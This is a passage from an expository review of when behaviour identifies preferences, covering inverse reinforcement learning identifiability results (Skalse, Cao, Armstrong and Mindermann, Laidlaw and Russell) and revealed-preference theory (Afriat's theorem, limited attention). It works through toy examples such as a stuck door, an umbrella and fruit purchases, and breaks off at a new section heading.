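The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that even a small change in the environment can make a learned reward function arbitrarily wrong. For any true reward function, any training and deployment environments, and any target number for each action in each state, some redistribution of the true reward fits the training environment perfectly but gives every action whose consequences have changed exactly its target number as expected reward in deployment. The result covers any data computed from the expected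 returns of actions, including optimal and softmax demonstrations.

A slightly worse door is enough, such as one that stuck 10% of the time during training and sticks 20% of the time in deployment. For any number L, a reward of −L when the door opens and 9L when it sticks averages 0 in training, but in deployment it averages 0.8 × (−L) + 0.2 × 9L = L. Going through the door therefore looks very good if L = 100 and very bad if L = −100.

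However, the theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, and when the change is small, the rival's rewards must be extreme. If the door went from sticking 10% of the time to 11%, an average of L would require rewards of −10L and 90L. A developer who has good reason to think no single event is worth that much can rule out the worst cases. The theorem also proves only that a bad rival exists, not that a learning algorithm would choose it.

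Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose developers learn rewards from city traffic. If the learned reward mixes drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country roads. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu, Luo and Levine disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A robot trained by an imitation method that ties its reward to the training dynamics failed completely. A second method learned the reward and the potential separately, and with that reward the robot developed a new crawling gait.

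That method has a guarantee only if the outcome of every action is certain and rewards depend on the state alone. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant, and the two rooms satisfy it. But the assumption that rewards depend only on the state may be false, and the recordings show that it is false here. If only the room mattered, staying and using the door would earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. The gap between the two actions would be the discounted difference in value between the study and the hall, so it would be the same size in both rooms, but the actual gaps are 0.4 and 1.9.

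### Recording the same person in a second setting

The developer can also collect data by recording what the person does once they know that the door is jammed. Staying and pushing then both leave them in the hall with the same future, so the choice depends only on the present rewards. With β = 1, the person would stay 62% of the time under the true reward and 0.02% of the time under the rival. A handful of observations would probably be enough to reject the rival.

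Combining the two settings recovers the whole reward function, up to a constant:

1. With the door jammed, the 62% shows that staying in the hall earns 0.5 more than trying the door.
2. With the door working, going still beat staying by 0.4. Being in the study at the next step must therefore be worth 0.9 more than being in the hall, or 1 before discounting.
3. In the study, staying beat leaving by 1.9. The better position at the next step accounts for 0.9 of this, so staying must earn 1 more than leaving.
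4. The value of the study is ten times the reward for staying there, and the value of the hall is the reward for going plus 0.9 times the value of the study. These values differ by 1 only if staying in the study earns 1 more than going there from the hall.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They assume softmax choice, with rewards that depend on state and action and are the same in both settings. The settings may differ in their transition probabilities or in the discount factor. Write γ and E for the discount factor and expectation in one setting, and γ̃ and Ẽ for those in the other. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equation

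w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a way of changing the reward without changing behaviour in that setting. The condition therefore means that no change escapes notice in both settings, apart from adding a constant. A jammed door satisfies it, but a hundred more houses with working doors would not.

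Amin and Singh had already studied people who never err. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of that work, observing such a person in several suitably chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an additive constant. The scale stays unknown because error-free choices don't show how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives.

Changing the discount factor would also work in the door example. An experimenter can't set a person's patience, but can lower the effective discount factor by announcing that the session may end after any step. A one-in-nine chance of ending lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to an effective 0.8, provided that nothing after the session depends on what the person did. The true reward then predicts that the person will stay in the hall 43% of the time, and the rival predicts 21%. About 20 observed choices would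 put those predictions two standard errors apart. If the effective discount factor fell only to 0.89, the predictions would be 40.4% and 38.0%, and the same separation would take about 1,700 choices. Cao and colleagues warn that two settings can satisfy the condition in theory and still be too similar to give stable estimates.

Deadlines can have the same effect. If everything ends after the next step, the person in the hall chooses between 0.5 and 0 with no future to consider, just as with the jammed door. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the reward at the end is known and the actions lead to paths that vary enough. Magnac and Thesmar had found that a final date does not solve the problem. The results are compatible because Magnac and Thesmar let rewards change between periods, so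 behaviour near the deadline need not reveal anything about earlier rewards.

The second setting helps only if the rewards carry over to it. Pushing a jammed door may be frustrating in a way that opening a working one is not. If so, the jam adds an unknown reward along with the new observation, and two rewards remain free, as before. The person must also know that the door is jammed, since someone who expects it to open will push it to get into the study.

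The reward may not need to be fully identified to be used in a new environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learned reward transfers if the training environments' transition probabilities are varied enough, even when some ambiguity remains.

### Actions with a known reward

Outside knowledge can replace a second setting. If the developer knows the reward of one action in each state, this knowledge supplies exactly the X missing numbers. Economists call such an action an anchor.

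Suppose the developer knows that staying in the hall earns 0.5 and leaving the study earns 0. Staying in the hall falls 0.4 short of the best action, so the value V of being in the hall satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.9V + 0.4, which gives V = 9. Leaving the study is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and staying in the study is worth 1.9 more, or 10. Going from the hall to the study therefore earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and staying in the study earns 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. These are the true rewards, and this time the constant is known too.

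A wrong anchor causes the same problem as setting the firm's scrap value to zero. If an analyst sets the rewards for going and for staying in the study to 0, when the reward for staying is really 1, they will get the short-sighted reward in the table.

Rawat and Rust describe a credible anchor in a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serialized fiction. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so the researchers set the reward for quitting, and everything after it, to zero. Knowing this reward is what helps, since Magnac and Thesmar show that an irreversible option adds nothing by itself.

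Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know the average reward of some reference way of behaving in each state, instead of the reward of a single action. Either way, the developer needs this knowledge for every state, which is hard when the system will encounter millions of them.

### Variables that affect only the future

Economists usually assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. To estimate one instead, they look for something that changes a person's prospects without changing the present reward. In a loyalty program, for example, a driver collects points with each purchase of petrol and gets a gift at a certain total. A tank of petrol is equally useful whether the driver has 10 points or 90, but the gift is closer at 90. If drivers buy more often as they approach the total, they must care about the future to some extent.

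*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) discusses this example and another from US drug insurance. Patients in one scheme paid 25% of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, while one who plans ahead cuts back before reaching it if they are close to the threshold late in the year.

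Abbring and Daljord prove that a variable of this kind generally narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, although many researchers had assumed that it identifies the discount factor. The set is finite if we can rule out values very close to 1. In one of their numerical examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data perfectly. The observed response depends both on how much people care about the future and on how much their prospects differ. Those prospects also depend on the discount factor, so a patient person facing a small difference can respond exactly as an impatient person does to a large one.

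In some problems only one discount factor fits. The standard example is Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, which erases the effect of earlier decisions. More generally, if taking the reference action n times in a row erases the effects of earlier choices, at most n discount factors can fit. A second variable of the same kind can also help narrow the possibilities, because the true discount factor has to fit both.

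These results require knowing the reward of the reference action, at least up to a constant. Abbring and Daljord treat finding that reward as a separate problem. A variable of this kind could show that the person in the hall plans ahead, but not whether they like the study or the door.

### Options that are sometimes unavailable

Changes in the available options can identify both the discount factor and the rewards. *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) studies choices in which an option is sometimes unavailable, with a probability that depends on what the person did earlier. It proves that, under mild conditions on the data, this variation identifies the discount factor and all the rewards up to a constant, even if the analyst doesn't know the reward of any action.

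The history has to go back at least two steps. Suppose a library suspends borrowers after two late returns in a row. Two borrowers get the same benefit from keeping a book for another week, but only one was late last time and risks suspension. Since their present rewards are the same, any difference in their behaviour must come from the future consequences. If the library suspended people after a single late return, both borrowers would face the same risk, so comparing them would not show the effect of those consequences.

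The comparison fails if having been late before changes how a borrower feels about being late again. The analyst also has to know which options were available at each step. A log of actions alone doesn't show whether a person rejected an option or never had it, so a developer who wants to use this kind of variation has to record the options as well as the choices.

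## What demonstrations reveal when beliefs and errors are unknown

A commuter takes an umbrella when it is already raining but not when the sky is only grey, and gets soaked about once a week. The commuter may not mind getting wet, or may hate it but underestimate how often a grey sky brings rain. An assistant that packs the commuter's bag should act differently in the two cases. The results in the previous section don't help here because they hold only if the developer knows how the person reasons.

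### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a true reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. The person's observed policy is π = p(R). To set aside any shortage of data, they suppose that the developer already knows π perfectly for every state.

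Their argument has three premises:

1. Behaviour is the result of applying a planner to a reward function.
2. Every reward function, combined with some planner, produces the observed behaviour.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not single out the true planner and reward.

If all three hold, behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, and the developer has to add assumptions about people.

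Premise 1 is easy to satisfy because the definition allows any planner. It requires the person to have a definite reward function, but dropping that requirement would only make the developer's task harder.

Premise 2 holds because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Recording the commuter in more settings helped with the jammed door, but it doesn't help here, because this planner can contain a separate habit for every setting. An assistant can't protect the person by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

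Such a planner implies that the commuter would behave in exactly the same way after coming to love the rain. No record contradicts this, because nobody has watched this commuter with different wants. The planner may still seem absurd, and the natural response is to prefer a less contrived explanation, which is why premise 3 matters most.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

Suppose the commuter does hate getting wet and underestimates the chance of rain. The table shows this true pair and four others that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate.

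| Pair | What the commuter wants | How the commuter reasons |
|---|---|---|
| True (p, R) | To stay dry without carrying an umbrella for nothing | Sensibly, apart from underestimating the chance of rain |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action earns 0 | Follows the same habits whatever the reward |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what they do: the usual action in each state earns 1 and any other earns 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
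| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly what they do: the usual action earns −1 and any other earns 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Sign-flipped (−p, −R) | To get wet, and to carry an umbrella for nothing | Does what the true planner would do for someone with the opposite wants |

The planner −p treats every reward function as its negative, so the two minus signs in the last row cancel out.

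Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, a few extra lines can apply the pair's planner to its reward, which gives π, and a few more can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra lines take c bits, no pair that fits can be more than c bits simpler than a degenerate one. The sign-flipped pair differs from the true pair by only two minus signs, so its complexity is within c bits of the true pair's.

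The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the code for the true pair is a single 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as changing a sign or applying a planner to a reward. That seems fair, because a language that made the true pair unusually short would need a good theory of human psychology built into it, so choosing it would mean assuming the answer.

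The size of c is a bigger weakness. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so with c = 20, the simplest pair could be about a million times more probable than a degenerate one. If the true pair were the simplest, this prior could still be enough to identify it.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that the true pair is far from the simplest. A complete account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants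 in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't settle these questions, the true pair contains information that the policy lacks, which makes it more complex than the degenerate pairs. The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, since nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable pair.

The result about the sign-flipped pair doesn't need the conjecture. Simplicity gives no general reason to prefer a reward function to its opposite.

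Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would still allow a mixed explanation that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

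### Normative assumptions

Nobody tries to infer preferences without any assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that a modest one, such as "people are roughly rational", is enough. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity alone too weak, but they see many options in between. These options are normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no observation of behaviour could establish. One example is "commuters generally don't want to get soaked". People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

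However, rough rationality isn't enough by itself. It rules out the anti-greedy and sign-flipped pairs, in which the commuter pursues the worst available option, but it still allows a reward of zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. It also allows R_π, because a flawless long-term planner with that reward would behave just like the commuter. The usual action earns 1 at every step, and any departure loses a point. With R_π, the commuter makes no mistakes and likes leaving the umbrella at home under grey skies. To exclude this explanation, the developer must also assume something about the reward, for example that it depends only on getting wet and on carrying the umbrella.

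### Probability and stakes

False beliefs are one part of the planner that a developer can do something about. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think his hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he has the four tens. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls in both cases. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell the two reward functions apart.

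The same ambiguity arises with quantities. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 2, and getting wet without one lowers it by L. A person who believes the chance of rain is q compares 2 with the expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind, q × L. This expected loss is 2 for someone who believes the chance is 20% and would lose 10 by getting wet, and also for someone who believes it is 50% and would lose 4. The softmax model predicts that both take the umbrella half the time. Varying the loss from carrying it, say with a heavier umbrella, would reveal q × L more precisely but would not separate q from L.

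These two hypotheses are a witness pair for an assistant with a better forecast. If the true chance of rain is 40%, the umbrella is worth carrying for the first person, whose expected loss without it is 4, but not for the second, whose expected loss is 1.6.

An experimenter can separate the factors by telling people the chance of rain and varying it. The person who would lose 10 starts to favour the umbrella at 20%, and the person who would lose 4 starts at 50%. In general, someone who switches at probability p* has L = 2/p*. Once the experimenter knows L, they can infer a person's beliefs from everyday choices. If a person with a loss of 10 takes the umbrella half the time under a grey sky, they must think the chance of rain is 20%.

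This works only if people believe the stated probability. Someone who would lose 10 but mentally halves every forecast switches at a stated 40%, which they treat as 20%. The developer, taking the 40% at face value, would wrongly infer a loss of 5.

### How many uncertain decisions it takes

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. It assumes that the right decision is always better than the wrong one. Only the relative losses from the two possible mistakes then matter, so the paper scales them to c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The best rule is to say yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. In the umbrella example, c = 2/L, which is 0.2 for one person and 0.5 for the other.

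The analyst looks for the probability at which the decisions change from no to yes. To estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. Here p_c measures how common the close calls are. At least a share p_c × ε of the cases must lie within ε above c, and the same share within ε below it. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If close calls are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

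If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data is enough to learn c. Any method will be badly wrong at least half the time for some value of c. In one of their examples, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveller. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about the official. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs personal freedom against public health. A developer who wants to learn how doctors or officials trade off two kinds of mistake should therefore record difficult cases.

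The theorem has demanding conditions. The analyst must know how likely yes is to be correct in each case, and the decision-maker must act on that same probability and minimize the expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax the condition on the decision-maker by allowing them to ignore some of the available information. Suppose a doctor in a hectic emergency room looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the analyst knows this, they can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements, and the same number of decisions is enough, provided that a higher c only ever changes decisions from yes to no. If the analyst doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, c may still be identifiable under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

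Other errors remain a problem. A doctor who reads all the evidence but overestimates every risk will treat patients at a lower true probability of a heart attack, and so will seem more worried about missing one than they are. Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible still leaves c unidentified, even with infinite data. They also note that people may not minimize expected loss at all.

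### Asking people what they believe

A developer could instead ask the commuter how likely rain is. If the answer is 20% and the commuter takes the umbrella half the time, then L = 10. But this assumes that people act on the probabilities they state. If the commuter repeats a forecast of 50% but acts on a hunch of 20%, the developer will infer L = 4.

Bets give people a reason to be accurate, but they don't reveal a person's beliefs unambiguously if the value of money to that person depends on the outcome. Decision theorists call this problem state-dependent utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. If money is worth the same to them in any weather, they must think the chance of rain is 50%. But if money is worth twice as much to them on a rainy day, when they need a taxi, they must think the chance is one-third,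 because ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how to derive a unique probability from a person's choices, but it is unique only if we treat each prize as equally valuable in every state of the world.

### Tasks with a known reward

A developer who knows what someone wants in a particular task may be able to infer the person's beliefs from their behaviour there. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a payoff of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With this assumption, and a restriction on the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers inferred from where players served how they thought each direction affected their chances.

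Economists more often make the opposite assumption, rational expectations. They assume people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It would lead to the wrong rewards for the commuter, whose beliefs about rain are false.

Tasks with known rewards can reveal how people plan as well as what they believe. A developer who uses that knowledge in other tasks has to assume that people reason the same way there. That assumption may not hold. For example, a tennis player who overrates serves to the left may have accurate beliefs about the weather.

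### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an algorithm could learn the planner instead of relying on a fixed model of it. The paper assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is strong, since people may use special rules of thumb for particular tasks, and it still does not rule out the sign-flipped pair. The paper therefore also assumed either that the rewards are known for some of the tasks or that the person plans almost optimally.

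They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on small grid maps. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Half of the demonstrators also made softmax errors. They trained a neural network to model the planner and then inferred the rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

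| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume error-free planning | 67% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner with no known rewards, starting from a near-optimal one | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner with no known rewards and no such starting point | −4% to 3% |

The last row shows what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without an assumption connecting behaviour to rewards, 8,000 demonstrations were almost useless for learning what the demonstrators wanted.

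Learning the demonstrator's planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the learned planners did worse than an exact planning algorithm when the demonstrator planned perfectly. The exact algorithm scored 98%, while the two learned planners scored about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. The loss comes from the limits of 2019 neural networks and could shrink with better ones, but better networks would still need the assumptions. The demonstrators were also simulated, and real people's biases may vary more from task to task.

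### Which errors in the choice model do harm

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the choice model a reward-learning method can tolerate when it infers rewards from behaviour.

| Error in the assumed model | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong β in softmax choice | Harmless: the reward still ranks all policies correctly |
| Softmax assumed, but the person follows some other rule under which the best action is the most frequent and no action has zero probability | The best policy is still correct, but the ranking of other policies may be wrong |
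| Error-free behaviour assumed, but the person makes errors | No guarantee |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Can be almost unrelated to the true reward |
| Slightly wrong transition probabilities | Can be almost unrelated to the true reward |

A wrong β is harmless because it only stretches or shrinks the rewards. This holds even if how careful people are depends on their reward function, as long as β is the same for all of one person's choices. Assuming no errors at all can be much worse. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that assumed error-free planning scored 87% when the demonstrator planned perfectly, but 8.5% when the same demonstrator made softmax errors.

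Assuming the wrong discount factor does harm through potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only under the discount factor used to define it. Suppose the person in the hall and the study prefers the study and discounts at 0.9, but the developer assumes 0.89. The short-sighted reward from the previous section fits the recordings under any discount factor. Under 0.89, it also fits after shaping with a potential of 1,000 in the study and 0 in the hall. Under 0.9, however, that shaping adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in the study. An assistant that learned this reward and then planned with the correct factor, 0.9, would keep the person in the hall forever.

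The assistant would choose correctly if it also planned with 0.89, so the danger here comes from learning with one discount factor and acting with another. The example also depends on extreme rewards, as the transfer theorem in the previous section does. With a potential of 10 instead of 1,000, the penalty would be only 0.1 and the assistant would still choose the study.

A false belief can have the same effect as a wrong transition probability, because the person is planning for a world that differs from the one in the developer's model. The forum post *Data for IRL* gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they know about it may infer that something along the long route is rewarding.

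Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed choice frequencies can produce a large error in the inferred reward. This is less serious than it sounds, because their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all their options, so a small error can reverse a slight preference. They suggest that it would be natural to exclude such weak preferences.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) uses a simulation to illustrate that errors from hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, matter too. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. Under a model that allows only for random errors, a planner would do the task immediately or never. Each day of delay therefore strengthens the mistaken conclusion that Alice doesn't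 care about finishing, and after six days the model assigns it near certainty. When she does finish, the estimate returns only to about its starting point, because the model treats her whole week as noise. A second model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never reaches the wrong conclusion.

A bias can even make demonstrations more informative if the developer models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The optimist's choice therefore reveals which reward is larger, but only to an observer who knows about the optimism.

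### Short records and long plans

People often do things they dislike to get something later. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small mistakes about how the plan works might bring it below 99%. Choosing the model with the better predictions would then select the wrong values. The model in which the person enjoys boring tasks would also predict that they would ignore a shortcut to the goal and continue with the task.

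If the recording stops before day 100, nothing in it shows the goal. *Data for IRL* gives a small example in which part of a path fits six different destinations. Recording more people for the same short time doesn't fix this, because a thousand one-day snapshots of different people don't show whether they have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. The developer needs long records of the same individuals, which econometricians call panel data.

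Some internet companies have such records, but they have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the records may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from following a few people through to the end of their plans than from adding millions of short sessions.

### Addiction

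Even a long record of someone's behaviour doesn't always reveal what they value. Steinhardt and Evans consider Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again anyway. One hypothesis is that Bob values smoking, and another is that he doesn't but smokes because he is addicted. Both can predict the same behaviour across a wide range of situations, including many not yet observed. They form a witness pair because an assistant should perhaps offer Bob cigarettes under the first hypothesis but not under the second.

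Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find Bob's true values even with data from infinitely many random situations. People decide between the two hypotheses using their experience of addiction and their understanding of what others care about, so this case calls for a normative assumption. One candidate is that people's choices come closer to their values when they have thought carefully, taken advice or tried the options first. A developer who accepts this assumption has a reason to record what Bob chooses under those conditions and to give those choices more weight than his daily cigarette purchases.

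## What choices from menus and budgets reveal

A single choice from a set of options is easier to interpret than a demonstration, because nothing further depends on the choice, while a demonstration is part of a plan that may be long or mistaken. Economists have studied such choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed that when people buy one bundle of goods but could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the one they bought.

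### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an observer has a list of someone's purchases and the prices at the time. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. It is strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less, because the person could have bought the other and had money left. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and has at least one strict link.

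For example, someone spends $6 on fruit each week. One week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and they buy three pears, although three apples would have cost only $3. The next week the prices are swapped, and they buy three apples, although three pears would have cost only $3. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so no utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit can explain both purchases.

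Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that utility maximization has no other testable consequence for data of this kind. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a modern statement. For any finite list of purchases, where x_t is the bundle bought at prices p_t, the following are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
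- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase at least as good as anything else the person could have afforded.

A computer can search for the numbers in the second condition by linear programming. If it finds them, they supply a utility function directly:

U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)]

Without the requirement that utility be strictly increasing, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would fit any purchases, just as a reward of zero fits any error-free demonstration.

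Passing the test shows that some utility function fits the purchases, but does not identify which one is the person's. Rescaling a function that fits, while keeping the bundles in the same order, gives another that fits, so the purchases don't show how strongly the person prefers one bundle to another, which the next section discusses. Usually, functions that order the bundles differently also fit. If prices never change and the person spends all of a rising income, the record will pass the test whatever they buy, because each new bundle costs more than any earlier budget allowed and no cycle can form.

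The same limit applies when the chooser is an AI system. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing language models during training when their answers to made-up choice problems violate conditions such as GARP. The penalty requires no human feedback, which saves money but also means it can't teach a model what people want. A model that consistently chose the wrong things would not be penalized. Consistency is still useful, because others can extract money from an inconsistent model through a series of trades. Andrews cites an early test, from 2023, in which GPT-3.5's choices from budgets were highly but not perfectly consistent.

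### Choosing a third budget

Now suppose the shopper makes these two purchases, spending $6 each time:

| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 1 pear | $9 |
| $2 | $1 | 1 apple, 4 pears | $9 |

An assistant that orders the shopper's fruit finds that the shop has only two ready-made boxes left, one with each of these bundles. The records don't show which to order, because the shopper could never afford one bundle when they bought the other. Two utility functions make the problem explicit, with a for the number of apples and b for pears:

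| | 4 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ = min(a + 2b + 1, 2a + b) | 7 | 6 |
| U₂ = min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 1) | 6 | 7 |

Both functions fit the shopper's purchases. At the first prices, for instance, a + 2b cannot exceed 6, so no affordable bundle gives more than 7 under U₁, and the shopper's purchase gives exactly 7. The functions come from Afriat's formula with both λ's equal to 1, which lets the utilities of the two bundles differ by up to 3 in either direction. U₁ and U₂ are a witness pair, and watching the shopper for another year at the same two sets of prices would not distinguish them.

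The records lack a budget that covers both bundles. If apples and pears each cost $1, a shopper with $5 could buy either bundle with nothing left over. Buying four apples and a pear would show that the shopper likes this bundle at least as much as the other, but they might be indifferent, since both cost the same. Raising the price of apples to $1.10 and the budget to $5.40 would remove that doubt. The apple-heavy bundle would then cost $5.40 and the other $5.10, so a shopper who still bought the first must strictly prefer it.

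However, the third budget might not settle which box to order. A shopper with utility U₁ would spend the $5 on three apples and two pears. That purchase rules out U₂, which predicts two apples and three pears, but it doesn't rule out every function that ranks the pear-heavy box higher. Separating one witness pair therefore doesn't always settle the decision. Offering the shopper just the two boxes would be safer, because the assistant could then order whichever one the shopper picks.

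In these examples, the variety of the budgets matters more than the number of purchases. Under standard regularity conditions, an observer who knew what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income could recover the shopper's whole ranking of bundles. A handful of budgets identifies that ranking only partially. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares learning from choices with asking people to describe their preferences, which could in principle be as precise as anyone likes. In an online experiment with real incentives, an AI agent nevertheless served people better, on the whole, when it received their past choices than when it received their written instructions, mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words.

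### When people overlook options

All of this assumes that people consider everything they could have chosen. Suppose a guest on a booking site picks hotel X from a list of X, Y and Z, but picks Y when the site lists only X and Y. These choices are inconsistent under standard revealed preference theory.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, explain such reversals by supposing that people have a stable order of preference but choose the best of the options they notice. On its own this explains too much, since someone who notices only the option they choose could have any preferences whatever. The model therefore adds one restriction. Write Γ(S) for the options a person notices in a menu S. Then

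Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

In words, taking away an option that the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. Masatlioglu and colleagues call a Γ with this property an attention filter. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results has an attention filter, because removing a hotel from the second page leaves the first page as it was.

The guest's reversal now shows that they noticed Z in the full list, because removing Z changed their choice. They chose X from that list, so they prefer X to Z. Their choices do not reveal whether they prefer X to Y. They may prefer X but overlook it when Z is missing, or prefer Y but overlook it when all three are listed.

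Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these reversals, linked into chains where possible, reveal everything about preferences that choices can reveal under the model. If a person's choices are consistent, there are no reversals, and we can infer nothing about their preferences under the model. We would expect consistent choices both from someone who weighs every option and from someone who sees only the one they take.

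Data about attention can fill the gap. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest getting it from eye-tracking and the logs of online shops. They also point out that if people always consider at least two options, every choice from a menu of two reveals a preference. To meet this condition, a developer could offer two options and record whether the person opened both.

The restriction on attention can fail too. Removing some products from a crowded shelf may help a shopper notice others, even if the shopper never noticed the removed ones. A reversal would then not show that the shopper had considered the missing option. Choices alone also don't reveal why someone passed over an option. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice can be rewritten as limited attention with a particular filter. They also find that limited attention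 supports the preferences inferred from those models, so the differences between these accounts of the choice process may matter less for welfare than for psychology.

### When choices change with the framing

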